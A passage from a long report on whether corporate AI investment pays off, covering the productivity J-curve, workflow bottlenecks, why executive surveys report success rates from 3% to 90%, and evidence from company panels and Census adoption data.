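The later gains were modest. Among firms still in the sample in 2021, those with one standard deviation more AI use in 2017 had about 0.8% more growth in employment over the four years, 0.5% more in revenue and 0.3% more in revenue per worker. McElheran and colleagues used a different measure of productivity for the earlier losses, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the results do not establish that the average adopter had made up its loss by 2021. The researchers could not identify the point at which the net return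 turns positive. They also warn that their estimates of later growth, the upward half of the J, are less reliable than those of the initial loss and probably too favourable.

The productivity losses were concentrated in plants at least 25 years old, where AI adoption led managers to drop routines that had worked. Front-line workers reviewed performance figures less often, and fewer of them knew the production targets. McElheran and colleagues estimate that the loss of such practices explains about half of the fall in productivity at these plants. Younger firms did better, as did firms that sought growth through new products and markets, but firms that competed on low cost did not.

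### The bottleneck argument

Even a company that gets through the dip will gain little if it has sped up the wrong step. Suppose an insurer's staff can read 200 claims a day, assess the damage for 80 and approve payment for 50. If an AI system triples the reading speed, the insurer still settles only 50 claims a day, because it can't approve more. If it doubles its approval capacity instead, it can settle 80 a day, the most its staff can assess. The insurer gains from faster reading only if it spends less on reading or moves some readers to approvals.

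*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) applies this reasoning to the whole economy. Computers can invert matrices (a standard mathematical operation) almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones calls such slow steps weak links, and argues that growth will speed up only once machines have taken over the vast majority of them. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) model this idea. They estimate that machines' productivity at individual tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. Automation raises growth by moving tasks from people to machines, but the tasks left to people then limit overall growth. According to a summary by Markus' Academy, a Princeton webinar series, the delay before explosive growth could be 75 years.

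That forecast is about explosive growth in a whole economy, which an insurer doesn't need in order to earn back the cost of an AI system. Its lesson that patience is not enough still applies to a single company. Under the J-curve, a company that has made the right investments can expect its returns to improve with time, but a company with a bottleneck can wait for years without improvement until somebody fixes it.

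### Telling a J-curve from a failure

In the first year of the table, the successful and failed projects have identical results. In the second, they differ by $1.5 million on output of about $90 million, a gap that ordinary changes in sales could easily hide. Output then recovers in both cases as the company stops investing, so a rebound from the lowest point doesn't show that a project has succeeded. Only a rise above the original level does, and in this example that takes until year 4.

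Managers can look for earlier signs, starting with whether the company has changed its procedures or trained its staff. If it has only paid for licences, it has built no hidden asset, and the J-curve is no reason to expect a later rise. Managers can also check whether finished work improves more where the system is running than in a comparison group. For the insurer, the measure is claims settled per day rather than claims read.

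A company with many projects can also check whether the older ones do better than the newer ones did at the same age. It has to include the projects it abandoned, or the record will look better than it is. It should also write down in advance what result it expects and by what date, because without a deadline it can explain any loss by saying it's too early.

Researchers face the same difficulty. *The Innovation Tax* (2026), a study of American banks, reports a J-curve in returns on assets. Relative performance worsened in the quarters before a bank first mentioned generative AI in its regulatory filings, then improved by 0.4 percentage points in the quarter of the mention. This is weak evidence, because a bank can mention AI long before or after it starts using it, and may be more willing to mention it in a good quarter. A reorganisation is also unlikely to pay off within three months.

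Babina, He and Jiang (2026) offer a better test in *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, measuring a firm's AI investment by how many people with AI skills it employs. They find that this investment is correlated with productivity growth in recent years but not over the previous decade. They attribute the gains to organisation capital, the lasting knowledge of how to produce things that a firm gains through experience. The University of Maryland's summary of the research, *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, reports that the gains build up over several years and are strongest at firms that started with less organisation capital.

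A technology that did not work would not produce this pattern. But AI improved enormously over the same years, so firms may be gaining from better tools rather than from investments they made long ago. The firms in the study also employ their own AI specialists, so their results are a poor guide to what a company that has only bought an assistant can expect.

Economists disagree about whether the upswing has begun in the economy as a whole. In February 2026, Brynjolfsson wrote that the United States was moving into a "harvest phase", but added that confirming the trend would take several more periods of growth. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, contrasts him with Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, who saw no sign of AI in the national data and was unsure whether there was a J-curve effect.

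### Could AI shorten the wait?

There are good reasons to expect AI to pay off sooner than electricity did. Factory owners had to wait for old buildings to wear out, while a company can start using an AI model in an afternoon. In a study of American firms, Baslandze, McClure and colleagues found that the typical AI adopter mostly rents its AI and so has added little capital per worker, unlike adopters in earlier waves of technology. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, accepts that bottlenecks slow the gains and that the economy may still be in the falling part of the J-curve. But he expects reorganisation, training and better tools to reveal the gains "sooner than later", and points to agents that have begun to do programming work people recently did by hand.

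Better AI could also remove the bottlenecks. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor objects that Jones assumes a fixed set of tasks and underestimates how general AI will become. In Jones's fastest scenario, economic growth reaches 13% by 2040, while the blogger expects at least 30%. In the insurer's case, a system that could also assess damage and approve payments would remove all three limits, if the insurer and its regulators allowed it to do that work.

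Rapid progress in AI can also lengthen the wait. If each new generation leads a company to redesign its work again, hidden investment stays high and keeps measured productivity down. Renting a model does not change who approves a payment or what employees know how to do, so the technical part of the delay is likely to shrink much faster than the organisational part.

### What outside engineers can supply

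Embedded engineers can do much of the work that makes up the J-curve's hidden investment, such as preparing data and redesigning processes. If they have done the same job elsewhere, they can avoid some of the mistakes that deepen the dip. They can also trace a whole process to find the step that limits its speed, which a department buying AI for its own use may never look for.

In the 2021 survey, however, only 12% of plant managers named a lack of expertise as a barrier to using AI, while 43% named cost and 28% a lack of suitable uses. Engineers can help find uses, and a supplier that absorbs their fees reduces the cost. But the 44% loss occurred at plants whose heavy use of AI depended on having the expertise, and those plants tended to be less digitised than average. A supplier that provides AI skills to a company whose data and routines are not ready could lead it into the same kind of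 loss.

The customer has to make some of the investment itself. Only its managers can change job descriptions, bonuses and who can approve payments, and its employees have to spend time learning the new process. Organisation capital comes from doing the work, so if the engineers do most of it, much of the knowledge will leave with them. A customer can reduce this risk by having its own staff build the system alongside the engineers and run it before the engineers leave.

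Outside engineers may also not know why a routine exists. At the older plants, the practices that disappeared had helped managers learn from front-line workers. Before a team replaces a weekly review or a whiteboard of production problems, it should find out what people use it for, and keep it until the new system does that job at least as well.

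## What executives say in surveys

If the J-curve applies to AI, many companies should report poor returns in their first years, and many do, though the number varies widely between surveys. In October 2026, the research firm Gartner reported that 3% of organisations had reached their desired cost savings through productivity. A year earlier, the Wharton business school found that 74% of leaders at large American companies saw a positive return on generative AI. Most of this gap arises because the two surveys asked different questions of different people.

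All these surveys rely on executives' own reports, which nobody checks against the accounts. An executive who reports a good return may have calculated it or formed an impression, and some don't have the figures to calculate it. Gartner (2026) surveyed 1,303 people between January and April at organisations with annual revenue of at least $50 million. It found that roughly 11% of organisations did not know what the respondent's department had spent on AI the year before. In an October release, Gartner (2026) reported that 44% of chief executives struggle to show stakeholders financial returns from AI.

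EY-Parthenon, EY's strategy consulting arm, found in October 2026 that only 14% of 100 UK chief executives could fully see both the costs and the returns of their AI. With a sample this small, the true share could be anywhere from about 7% to 21%, even if the executives had been picked at random. A company without this visibility can still earn a good return.

### Gartner's 3% and other results from autumn 2026

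Gartner presented the 3% figure at a conference for human resources (HR) managers. Gibson (2026), in *Three actions HR must take to realise growth from AI*, reports that 97% of organisations are "unable to achieve desired cost savings through productivity alone". This test is hard to pass because the savings must reach the desired amount and come only from productivity. A company that wanted to save $10 million and saved $9 million would fail. A company that used AI to replace an outside contractor may have saved money without making its own staff more productive.

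News coverage was less precise than Gartner's wording. TechSpot's *Gartner says only 3% of organizations are getting AI cost savings* (2026) describes the 3% in one place as organisations that exceed their savings targets through productivity gains. Elsewhere, it describes the other 97% as unable to achieve cost savings through productivity alone, omitting Gartner's word "desired". That omission excludes companies that saved money but missed their targets, which Gartner's wording would count in the 97%. Neither article gives the sample or the question behind the figure, although both give samples for some of Gartner's other results.

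Gibson reports that Gartner surveyed 1,865 employees in the second quarter of 2026 and found that only 21% of the time AI freed went into more innovative work. This figure is relevant to realised savings but doesn't measure the share realised, because innovative work may never earn any money, and some of the other 79% may have gone into ordinary work that did, such as answering more customers.

A second Gartner survey, with a clearer design, asked 2,002 chief information officers (CIOs) and other technology executives about their plans and results between May and July 2026. *‘Volume is not value’ when it comes to AI* (Gibson, 2026) reports that only 13% of CIOs said their organisation had realised "significant or transformational value" from AI. A company with a modest profit on its AI spending would probably not meet that description. Among the CIOs, 58% were under more pressure to deliver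 cost improvements from AI, and 51% expected AI to raise the total cost of owning technology.

Another 3% figure, easily confused with Gartner's, circulated in November. *Why HR may be the bottleneck and the fix* (Stoller, 2026) reports that the AI-Driven Enterprise (AIDE) Institute looked at nearly 17,000 AI projects at S&P 500 companies. Just 3% of the projects, or about 500, reported a financial result such as a cost saving or new revenue. Of the 479 projects that named Anthropic or its model Claude, 12 (about 2.5%) did so. Most of the reported benefits were time savings.

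AIDE's figure shows how rarely companies report financial gains, but some gains may go unreported because a company doesn't want competitors to copy a profitable system or never measured the effect. Still, companies tend to publicise their successes, so the low share is striking. Paul Cheek, the MIT professor who runs the institute, told Stoller that most companies "have yet to realize a real financial benefit from much of anything at all". His explanation, which resembles the bottleneck argument, is that engineering teams have taken up AI while HR, legal and finance departments lag behind and hold up the work.

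*'The progress is real'* (Hale, 2026) reports more positive findings from Deloitte that month. Some companies were finally seeing a return on AI but still lacked insight into what works. Without that insight, a company has little basis for choosing its next project.

### Chief executives before the launch

When Microsoft launched Frontier Company in July 2026, the best-known recent survey of chief executives was PwC's, published that January and covering 4,454 chief executives in 95 countries. PwC asked what AI had done to their revenue and costs over the previous 12 months, and 56% reported no significant benefit to either. ITPro reports that one in eight had seen benefits to both and about a third to only one.

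PwC's previous survey, from January 2025, shows how much the results depend on the question asked. In it, 56% of chief executives said that generative AI had made their employees' use of time more efficient, while about a third said that it had raised revenue or profit. The same percentage could therefore be reported as evidence of AI's success in one year and of its failure in the next. Both results can be accurate, because the earlier question was about time and the later one was about money.

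McKinsey's *The State of AI in 2025*, published in November 2025, reported on a survey that asked 1,993 people in 105 countries how much AI had contributed to their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes (EBIT), a measure of operating profit. Only 39% reported any effect, and most of those attributed less than 5% of EBIT to AI. McKinsey classed about 6% of respondents as "high performers" because they attributed at least 5% of EBIT to AI and also described its value as significant.

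A 5% effect on EBIT is a high bar for a project. A company with an operating profit of $100 million that spends $1 million on AI would need the project to bring in $5 million to reach it. A project that brought in $2 million would have an ROI of 100% and still fall short. McKinsey's 6% therefore reflects how large AI has become in a company's finances more than whether it is profitable.

In *The Widening AI Value Gap* (2025), which drew on a survey of about 1,250 executives, Boston Consulting Group (BCG) placed a similarly low 5% of companies in its top category, those that achieve value from AI at scale. Sixty percent reported minimal improvement in revenue and costs despite substantial investment. BCG sorts companies by how far they have developed a set of capabilities, such as leadership, data and skills. The 5% figure therefore largely measures maturity, and a company outside the top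 group may still earn more from AI than it spends.

For its 2025 CEO study, IBM asked 2,000 chief executives about their AI projects rather than their companies as a whole. They said that only 25% of the projects had delivered the return they expected and that 16% had spread across the whole enterprise. The 25% figure depends on what each executive expected. A project that returned 20% would count as a success for an executive who expected 10% but a failure for one who expected 50%.

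The advisory firm Teneo's survey comes closest to the ROI formula because it compared returns with costs rather than with expectations. Teneo surveyed more than 350 chief executives of public companies in October and November 2025 and found that fewer than half of AI projects had returned more than they cost, meaning an ROI above zero, according to *CEOs Will Keep Spending On AI Despite Poor Returns* (Mousicos, 2025). Even so, 68% of the chief executives planned to spend more in 2026.

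That plan is consistent with the J-curve, because a chief executive who expects returns to be delayed has reason to keep investing. Among heads of companies with revenue of at least $10 billion, 84% thought returns would take more than six months to appear, while 53% of the 400 institutional investors surveyed expected them sooner. In a 2025 survey of 1,854 executives in Europe and the Middle East, Deloitte found that a typical AI project took two to four years to reach a satisfactory return. Only 6% reported payback within a year. But executives who feared falling behind would also spend more. In IBM's study, 64% said this fear had led them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood the value.

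### The favourable surveys

Wharton's survey has the most favourable result of the well-known surveys that ask about financial return. *Accountable Acceleration* (2025), by Wharton and the consultancy GBK Collective, reports a survey of about 800 decision-makers at American companies with at least 1,000 employees and more than $50 million in revenue. Seventy-four percent said they saw a positive return, and 72% said their organisation formally measured the ROI of generative AI, using indicators such as profitability and employee productivity.

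The second number somewhat supports the first, since most respondents say they have measurements to rely on. However, a company that measures productivity and calls it ROI may be counting all the time saved, not just the realised share.

Wharton's respondents also work for large companies, which have an advantage. crypto.news reports that in a Deloitte survey of private companies, 64% of those with revenue of at least $500 million had achieved a moderate to significant return on AI, compared with 11% of smaller ones. The earlier example of an AI assistant for office staff suggests one reason, which is that smaller companies spread implementation spending over fewer people. If the company had 100 staff instead of 1,000 but still paid $400,000 for implementation, it would spend $436,000 in the first year to free time worth about $367,000, so it would lose money even if it turned all of that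 time into financial gains.

Survey results depend on who answers. Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026) surveyed over 3,000 leaders who were directly involved in their companies' AI initiatives. Two-thirds reported gains in productivity and efficiency, but only 20% said that AI was already increasing revenue. People who run AI projects know them best, but their budgets and reputations depend on those projects. The sample also leaves out companies with no AI initiative.

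Deloitte Canada (2026) reported even more positive results in July. Of the senior leaders it surveyed, 90% had seen positive effects on productivity over the past year and 88% were confident that they could measure the ROI of AI. The indicators they cited most often were productivity gains and cost savings, while fewer cited revenue growth. The 88% is hard to reconcile with EY-Parthenon's 14%, even allowing for differences in country and wording, though being confident that one can measure a return is a much lower standard than having a full view of it.

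People's positions within a company also affect their answers. Gartner (2025) reported that 88% of HR leaders saw no significant business value from AI tools. In its July 2025 survey of 2,986 employees, 62% said AI had saved them time, and 7% said they had lost time because of it. Those in the roles most relevant to AI saved an average of 1.5 hours a day. Managers were in between, with 45% saying AI had met their expectations for improving their team's work. Employees notice when a task goes faster, managers see whether the team finishes more, and HR leaders may see only that staff numbers and costs have hardly changed.

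### The MIT report and its 95%

The claim that 95% of corporate AI projects fail has spread more widely than any other figure on AI returns. It comes from *The GenAI Divide* (July 2025), by Aditya Challapally and three colleagues at MIT NANDA, a project that develops infrastructure for networks of AI agents. The report opens with the statement that 95% of organisations were getting "zero return" on generative AI, despite investments of $30 billion to $40 billion.

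In the first half of 2025, the researchers interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, collected questionnaires from 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, and reviewed more than 300 AI initiatives that companies had made public. They then estimated how many organisations had reached each stage with each of two kinds of tool.

| Stage | General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT | Tools built for a specific task |
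|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 80% | 60% |
| Piloted | 50% | 20% |
| Successfully implemented | 40% | 5% |

The famous 95% includes every organisation outside the bottom-right cell. If the percentages in that column all refer to the same set of organisations, 40% never investigated a task-specific tool, another 40% investigated one but never ran a pilot, and only 15% ran a pilot that did not succeed. On that reading, 25% of the organisations that ran a pilot succeeded (5 out of 20), the same as the share of initiatives that met expectations in IBM's study.

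Forty percent of organisations (bottom-left cell) had successfully implemented a general-purpose assistant, but the researchers left these out of the 5% because they saw the assistants as improving individuals' productivity rather than the company's profit. That choice is defensible, but "zero return" is a much stronger phrase than the evidence supports, because the researchers did not rule out that some of these organisations had turned the time saved into profit.

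The report's definition of success is also loose. A task-specific tool counted as successfully implemented if users or executives said it had a marked and lasting effect on productivity or on profit and loss, so a tool could succeed without affecting profit. Elsewhere, the researchers describe success as deployment beyond the pilot stage with measurable KPIs, and say they looked for an effect on ROI six months after the pilot. Six months is too short to judge a project whose returns follow a J-curve.

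The sample is too small for a precise figure. Five percent of 52 organisations is fewer than three, and 5% of 153 questionnaires is about eight. People who attend industry conferences are not typical of business leaders, and public announcements often omit financial results. The researchers described the figures as only directionally accurate, because they came from interviews rather than company accounts, and warned that definitions of success might differ between organisations. Few of the people who repeated the number mentioned these caveats. TechSpot, for example, summarises the report as saying that 95% of AI implementations don't increase profits.

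The researchers blame the failures mainly on a "learning gap", meaning that most corporate AI tools do not remember feedback or adapt to the way a company works. They recommend agents that can learn and cooperate through shared protocols, and NANDA is developing one such protocol. The diagnosis may be right, and it resembles the learning loop in Nadella's essay, but it favours the project's own technology.

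The report's comparison of outside partnerships with in-house projects is the most relevant part for Microsoft's case, because it favors suppliers of embedded engineers. Tools that companies developed with an outside partner reached deployment about 67% of the time, compared with about 33% for tools they built themselves.

But deploying a tool is a lower standard than earning a return on it. Whatever the mix of partnerships and in-house projects, the overall deployment rate must lie between 33% and 67%, which is above the 25% success rate for pilots in the table. So either some deployed tools did not succeed, or the figures come from different samples. The companies also chose whether to buy or build. They may have bought tools for common problems, such as reading invoices, and built their own for unusual problems that no supplier had solved. In that case, the partnerships would have done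 better even if the partners had added nothing. The researchers acknowledged that the results were self-reported and might not account for all such differences.

The comparison is therefore a reason to test embedded engineers, but weak evidence that they double a customer's chances. It also mixes several kinds of partner. A company that buys a finished product and has it customised counts as having an outside partner, even if no engineer from the supplier ever worked on site.

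### Why the results range from 3% to 90%

The table lists the main results from lowest to highest. Most rows give a share of organisations or respondents, but three give a share of projects.

| Publisher and date | Respondents | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner, October 2026 | Not stated | Desired cost savings through productivity alone | 3% |
| MIT NANDA, July 2025 | 52 organisations interviewed, 153 leaders surveyed | Task-specific tool with a marked, lasting effect on productivity or profit | 5% |
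| BCG, September 2025 | About 1,250 executives | Achieving AI value at scale | 5% |
| McKinsey, November 2025 | 1,993 people in business | At least 5% of EBIT and significant value | 6% |
| PwC, January 2026 | 4,454 chief executives | Higher revenue and lower costs | About 12% |
| Gartner, October 2026 | CIOs in a survey of 2,002 technology executives | Significant or transformational value | 13% |
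| EY-Parthenon, October 2026 | 100 UK chief executives | Full view of costs and returns | 14% |
| IBM, May 2025 | 2,000 chief executives | Projects that delivered the expected return | 25% of projects |
| McKinsey, November 2025 | 1,993 people in business | Any effect on EBIT | 39% |
| PwC, January 2026 | 4,454 chief executives | Higher revenue, lower costs or both | 44% |
| Teneo, December 2025 | More than 350 chief executives | Projects that returned more than they cost | Under 50% of projects |
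| Wharton, October 2025 | About 800 decision-makers at large US companies | Positive return on generative AI | 74% |
| Deloitte Canada, July 2026 | Senior leaders in Canada | Positive effect on productivity | 90% |
| Gartner, September 2026 | High performers in a survey of 1,303 | Projects with a positive return | 81% of projects |

The last row describes a selected group, so it is not comparable with the others. Among the rest, results are generally lowest when the publisher asks about a full target or a large effect on the whole company, higher when it asks about any financial gain, and highest when it asks about productivity.

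The same company could report good or bad results from AI, depending on what a survey asks. Suppose a manufacturer with an operating profit of $100 million spends $4 million on ten AI projects in a year and gets $5 million in benefits, half its $10 million target. Three of the projects earn more than they cost, and staff in most departments save some time.

| Question | The manufacturer's answer |
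|---|---|
| Has AI made your staff more productive? | Yes |
| Is your return on AI positive? | Yes, ROI is 25% |
| What share of your AI projects returned more than they cost? | 30% |
| Did AI contribute at least 5% of operating profit? | No, the net gain is 1% |
| Did you achieve the savings you wanted? | No, only half |

This manufacturer would be counted in both Wharton's 74% and Gartner's 97%. Its chief executive might honestly tell PwC that AI had brought no significant benefit, because an extra $1 million is hard to notice when profit changes by several million dollars a year for other reasons. The head of AI, who sees the results of each project, would be more likely to report a success.

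The example also shows why the share of successful projects is a poor measure of return. Seven of the ten projects lost money, but the other three more than made up for the losses. A company that tries many cheap ideas and expands the few that work can have a low success rate and a high ROI. Another could succeed with nine small projects and lose all the gains on one large one. To calculate a return, a survey would have to collect each project's cost and benefit as well as the number that succeeded.

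### Are returns rising?

Repeated editions of a survey might show whether companies are moving up the J-curve, which a single edition can't. They suggest that more companies now see some benefit, but there is little sign that large benefits have become common.

Gartner's figures changed the least. In October 2025, Gartner (2025) reported that only one in five AI initiatives achieved a measurable ROI and one in 50 delivered disruptive value. A year later, the firm said that a use case still had a one-in-five chance of success, although the number of use cases had grown quickly. Total benefit can rise even if the success rate stays the same. At that rate, a company that expanded from 10 use cases to 30 would have six successes instead of two, but it would also be paying for 24 failures instead of eight.

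PwC's results are also nearly flat. In January 2025, 32% of chief executives reported higher revenue from generative AI. In January 2026, 30% reported higher revenue from AI in general. Because the questions differed, the two-point difference means little, but the lack of an increase is still surprising, since the second question was broader and was asked a year later.

McKinsey's surveys look more encouraging. In July 2024, more than 80% of respondents saw no tangible effect of generative AI on their organisation's EBIT. A year later, when the question covered AI in general, 61% reported no effect. The broader question probably explains some of the fall, because older kinds of AI, such as demand forecasting systems, had years to pay off before generative AI arrived.

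BCG's numbers moved the same way. In 2024, it said that 74% of companies had yet to show tangible value from AI, and in 2025, 60% reported minimal gains. The top group grew only from 4% to 5%. BCG changed its categories between the two reports, which may explain part of the drop from 74% to 60%.

These publishers survey a different group of people each time. If companies that gave up on AI stop answering, the average improves without any company doing better. If AI spreads to less experienced companies, the average can fall while every earlier adopter improves. Economists' company panels handle this much better because they question the same firms repeatedly.

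The McKinsey, Wharton and MIT NANDA surveys also cover experience only up to mid-2025, when agents were far less capable than they are at the end of 2026. Gartner's more recent surveys cover some of the progress since then, and the success rate in them has not changed, which suggests that better models alone have not been enough to make most projects pay.

### Who publishes the surveys

Nearly all these publishers sell something to companies that use AI. Deloitte, PwC, EY, McKinsey, BCG and IBM sell AI consulting, and IBM also sells AI software. Microsoft Frontier Company will reach customers through consulting firms including PwC and EY. Gartner sells research and advice to the executives it surveys, and its September release ends by promoting its conferences and AI tool. Teneo advises chief executives. Wharton is a business school, but its research partner is a consultancy.

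The firms that publish these surveys can benefit from either good or bad results. A finding that AI pays off encourages companies to buy more of it, while a finding that most companies fail encourages them to hire help. Deloitte has published some of the most favourable figures and BCG some of the least, although both sell similar services. The commercial interest is easier to see in the recommendations, which usually call for skills the publisher sells. Plainly worded results, such as PwC's 56%, are therefore more trustworthy than labels the publisher designed, such as "high performer".

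### What the better performers say they do

Several surveys support Althoff's advice to redesign work before adding AI. In July 2025, Gartner surveyed 1,973 managers and found that business units that redesigned their work were twice as likely to exceed their revenue goals as those that only deployed AI and encouraged staff to use it. McKinsey's high performers were nearly three times as likely as others to have fundamentally redesigned individual workflows. In Gartner's 2026 survey of technology executives, organisations with explicit plans to redesign jobs for people working with agents were 2.4 times as likely to be among the leaders Gartner calls "vanguards". Gibson reports that only 4% of CIOs had such plans.

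By contrast, organisations with higher returns reported job cuts at almost the same rate as those with modest or negative returns, according to Digital Terminal's *Gartner Highlights Disconnect Between AI Savings and Business Value*. About 80% of organisations that were piloting or deploying autonomous systems reported reducing their workforce. Although job cuts should be the most direct way to turn saved time into lower costs, a company may make them before its AI system can do the work, or spend the savings on the system and on correcting its mistakes.

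None of these results shows that redesign causes higher returns, because good management may explain both, and a unit with growing sales can more easily spare the time for redesign. TechInformed makes a similar objection to Gartner's September release, which did not show that the high performers' management practices had caused their results. It also notes that Gartner did not define the minimum for a positive return.

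In that release, the high performers reported positive returns on 81% of their AI initiatives. Gartner defines them as companies that constantly track ROI, manage their AI projects as a portfolio, and shift money away from weak projects or stop them. Stopping weak projects can raise the percentage by itself. If a company has ten projects and five pay off, its success rate is 50%. If it then stops four of the failures and reports only on the projects still running, its success rate rises to five out of six, or 83%. Stopping the failures saves money from then on, but it doesn't make any project more profitable or recover what the company already spent on those four.

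The same release suggests that companies often choose AI projects because they are popular. Gartner found that IT leaders most often pursued AI for detecting security threats and automating the IT help desk (54% each), followed by writing and revising code (44%). The uses with the largest share of leaders reporting a positive return were managing IT equipment and its costs (40%), generating artificial data (28%) and writing code (23%), the only use on both lists. This gives some support to having engineers start from a customer's particular problem, as Althoff says his will. However, help-desk and security projects may also have benefits that are harder to express in money, such as preventing an attack.

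The survey findings on pilots are less favourable to Microsoft. Organisations with rules for when a pilot should not go into production were 2.3 times as likely to be among Gartner's vanguards, but only 31% of CIOs had such rules. Those with rules for abandoning low-value systems already in production were 2.6 times as likely, and only 17% of CIOs had them. The link may again reflect good management in general, but the rules are easy to write. A customer that follows Microsoft's slogan and skips the pilot gives up its first chance to stop, so it has a greater need for a rule on switching off systems already in production.

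## What company panels and national records show

Consultancy surveys can suffer from selection bias, because companies that are proud of their AI projects may be more willing to answer questions about them. Economists at central banks and universities have tried to avoid this by surveying companies they had recruited for other reasons, and by checking official records of pay, staff numbers and sales. Most find that AI has spread widely but that the average company has so far gained very little from it.

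### Nearly 6,000 executives in four countries

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) put the same questions to senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. The executives belong to standing panels regularly surveyed about sales and staff. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, the Bank of England, the Bundesbank and Macquarie University run the panels and added the AI questions later, so interest in AI did not determine who joined. In the United States and the United Kingdom, the panels' answers on sales and employment have tracked national figures closely for about a decade.

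| Country | Firms using AI | No effect on productivity in past three years | No effect on jobs in past three years | Expected productivity gain over next three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 78% | 91% | 89% | 2.3% |
| United Kingdom | 71% | 89% | 89% | 1.9% |
| Germany | 65% | 91% | 95% | 0.9% |
| Australia | 59% | 79% | 81% | 0.9% |
| All four | 69% | 89% | Over 90% | 1.4% |

Productivity here means sales per employee. The executives chose from five answers, ranging from a large fall to a large rise. To calculate an average, the researchers counted a small change (under 5%) as 2.5% and a large one as 7.5%. On average, AI had raised productivity by 0.29% in three years. Only about 11% of firms reported any effect, so the average among those firms was about 2.6%. An executive who suspected a gain of 0.2% would probably have chosen "no impact", so the overall average may be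 slightly too low.

Light use is one likely reason for the small effect. The most common application was generating text, which 41% of firms did. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and 28% did not use it at all.

Whether 0.29% is a good return depends on what firms spent to get it. Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026) asked the American panel about this spending in March for *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI*. Firms spent an average of $1,358 per employee on AI in 2025, including software, hardware, training and IT support, and planned to spend $2,068 in 2026. A few heavy spenders account for much of this. More than half of the firms planned to spend no more than $200 per employee in 2026, while the top tenth planned to spend at least $2,800.

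Suppose a firm with sales of $300,000 per employee achieves the average gain. It sells about $870 more per employee each year and might keep $300 of that after paying for materials and other costs. Its ROI for the year is 50% if it spends $200 per employee on AI, but about −78% if it spends $1,358. A tiny gain can be a good return for a firm that has bought a few subscriptions, but a firm that hires engineers to rebuild its processes needs a much larger gain.

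The executives expect AI to raise productivity almost five times as much over the next three years as it did over the last three, although 60% still expect no effect. They also expect AI to reduce employment at their firms by 0.7%. Their productivity forecast works out at a little under 0.5% a year, which lies between two predictions that Yotzov and colleagues cite. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise American productivity by at most 0.66% over a decade, while Briggs and Kodnani expect generative AI to add up to 1.5 percentage points a year. The panel members have a good record of predicting their own sales a year ahead, which is some reason to trust their forecast, but the effects of a fast-changing technology over three years are much harder to predict.

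The four panels are to repeat the AI questions twice a year from 2026. *The Central Bank Measured Me And Found Me Underwhelming* (Hermes, 2026) cites the Bank of England's November 2026 Monetary Policy Report as saying that British businesses put AI's contribution to productivity at about 0.5% over three years. That would be roughly double what they reported at the start of the year. The source is a blog written in the voice of an AI system, so readers should check the figure against the Bank's report before relying on it.

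### Why the Census Bureau counts far fewer users

The US Census Bureau reports much lower adoption than the 78% in the executive panel. Every two weeks it asks a representative sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives a national rate of 19.8% for the period ending 3 May 2026. The rate was 39.7% in the information sector, 33.9% in finance and insurance, and around 14% in retail. A dashboard by Poleg, with figures to 9 August, shows adoption ranging from roughly a fifth of the smallest firms to more than a third of the largest.

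Until November 2025, the Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". A bakery that used a chatbot to write job advertisements could honestly answer no, because the chatbot did not help to make bread. The Bureau now asks about AI "in any business function", so the same bakery would answer yes.

About 9% of firms used AI in mid-2025 under the survey question's old wording, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). By December, under the new wording, the rate was 18%. Much of that jump may come from the new question, so a chart that joins the two series may overstate how fast adoption grew. Between December and May, with the wording unchanged, the rate stayed between 17% and 20%.

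Part of the gap between the Census Bureau's rate and the executive panel's 78% comes from weighting. The Census rate counts every firm equally, whereas the panel's rate gives more weight to firms with more employees, as TechInformed explains. Firms with at least 250 employees make up only 0.9% of American firms but provide 56.2% of employment. Weighting can't explain the whole gap, because only 37% of these larger firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI. Smaller firms used it less, so weighting the Bureau's answers by employment could not raise the total above 37%.

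Differences between the questions probably explain much of the remaining difference between the surveys. Executives on the panel see a list of technologies and tick any that their firm currently uses. Someone who has forgotten that the marketing department makes images with AI may remember on seeing "visual content creation". The Census question offers no such reminder and covers only two weeks.

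Neither rate measures how much a firm uses AI. A manufacturer where one employee summarises emails with AI counts as a user, and so does a bank with agents in every department. In November, economists described American use as "wide but shallow", according to Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026). If they are right, AI could have almost no effect on productivity even when the adoption rate is high.

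### Finance executives' two answers

Another survey suggests that executives perceive more benefit than one would infer from their firms' revenue and staff numbers. In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 finance executives, most of them chief financial officers, between November 2025 and January 2026. Most came from a quarterly panel run by Duke University and the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta. The median firm had 118 employees.

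The researchers measured productivity in two ways. They asked directly how much AI had changed output per worker, and separately how much it had changed revenue and the number of employees. From the separate answers they calculated an implied gain:

implied productivity gain = AI's effect on revenue growth − AI's effect on employment growth

If AI raised a firm's revenue by 0.5% and reduced its staff by 0.1%, for example, the implied gain would be 0.6%. The average implied gain across the survey was also 0.6% for 2025, but the same executives reported a gain of 1.8% when asked directly. For 2026, their answers implied a gain of 1.8%, but they expected 3.0% when asked directly.

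Two-thirds of the improvement that executives perceived in 2025 had not yet appeared as more revenue per employee, a gap like the one between time saved and realised saving. Baslandze and colleagues think likely reasons include delay and improvements in quality that do not yet bring in revenue. In all four broad sectors they studied, the gain executives perceived in 2025 is about the same as the implied gain in revenue per employee that executives expect in 2026. But the 2026 figure is those executives' own forecast. If the implied gain for 2026 turns out to be close to 1.8%, delay will look like a much stronger explanation. If it stays near 0.6%, much of the perceived improvement is probably never reaching revenue.

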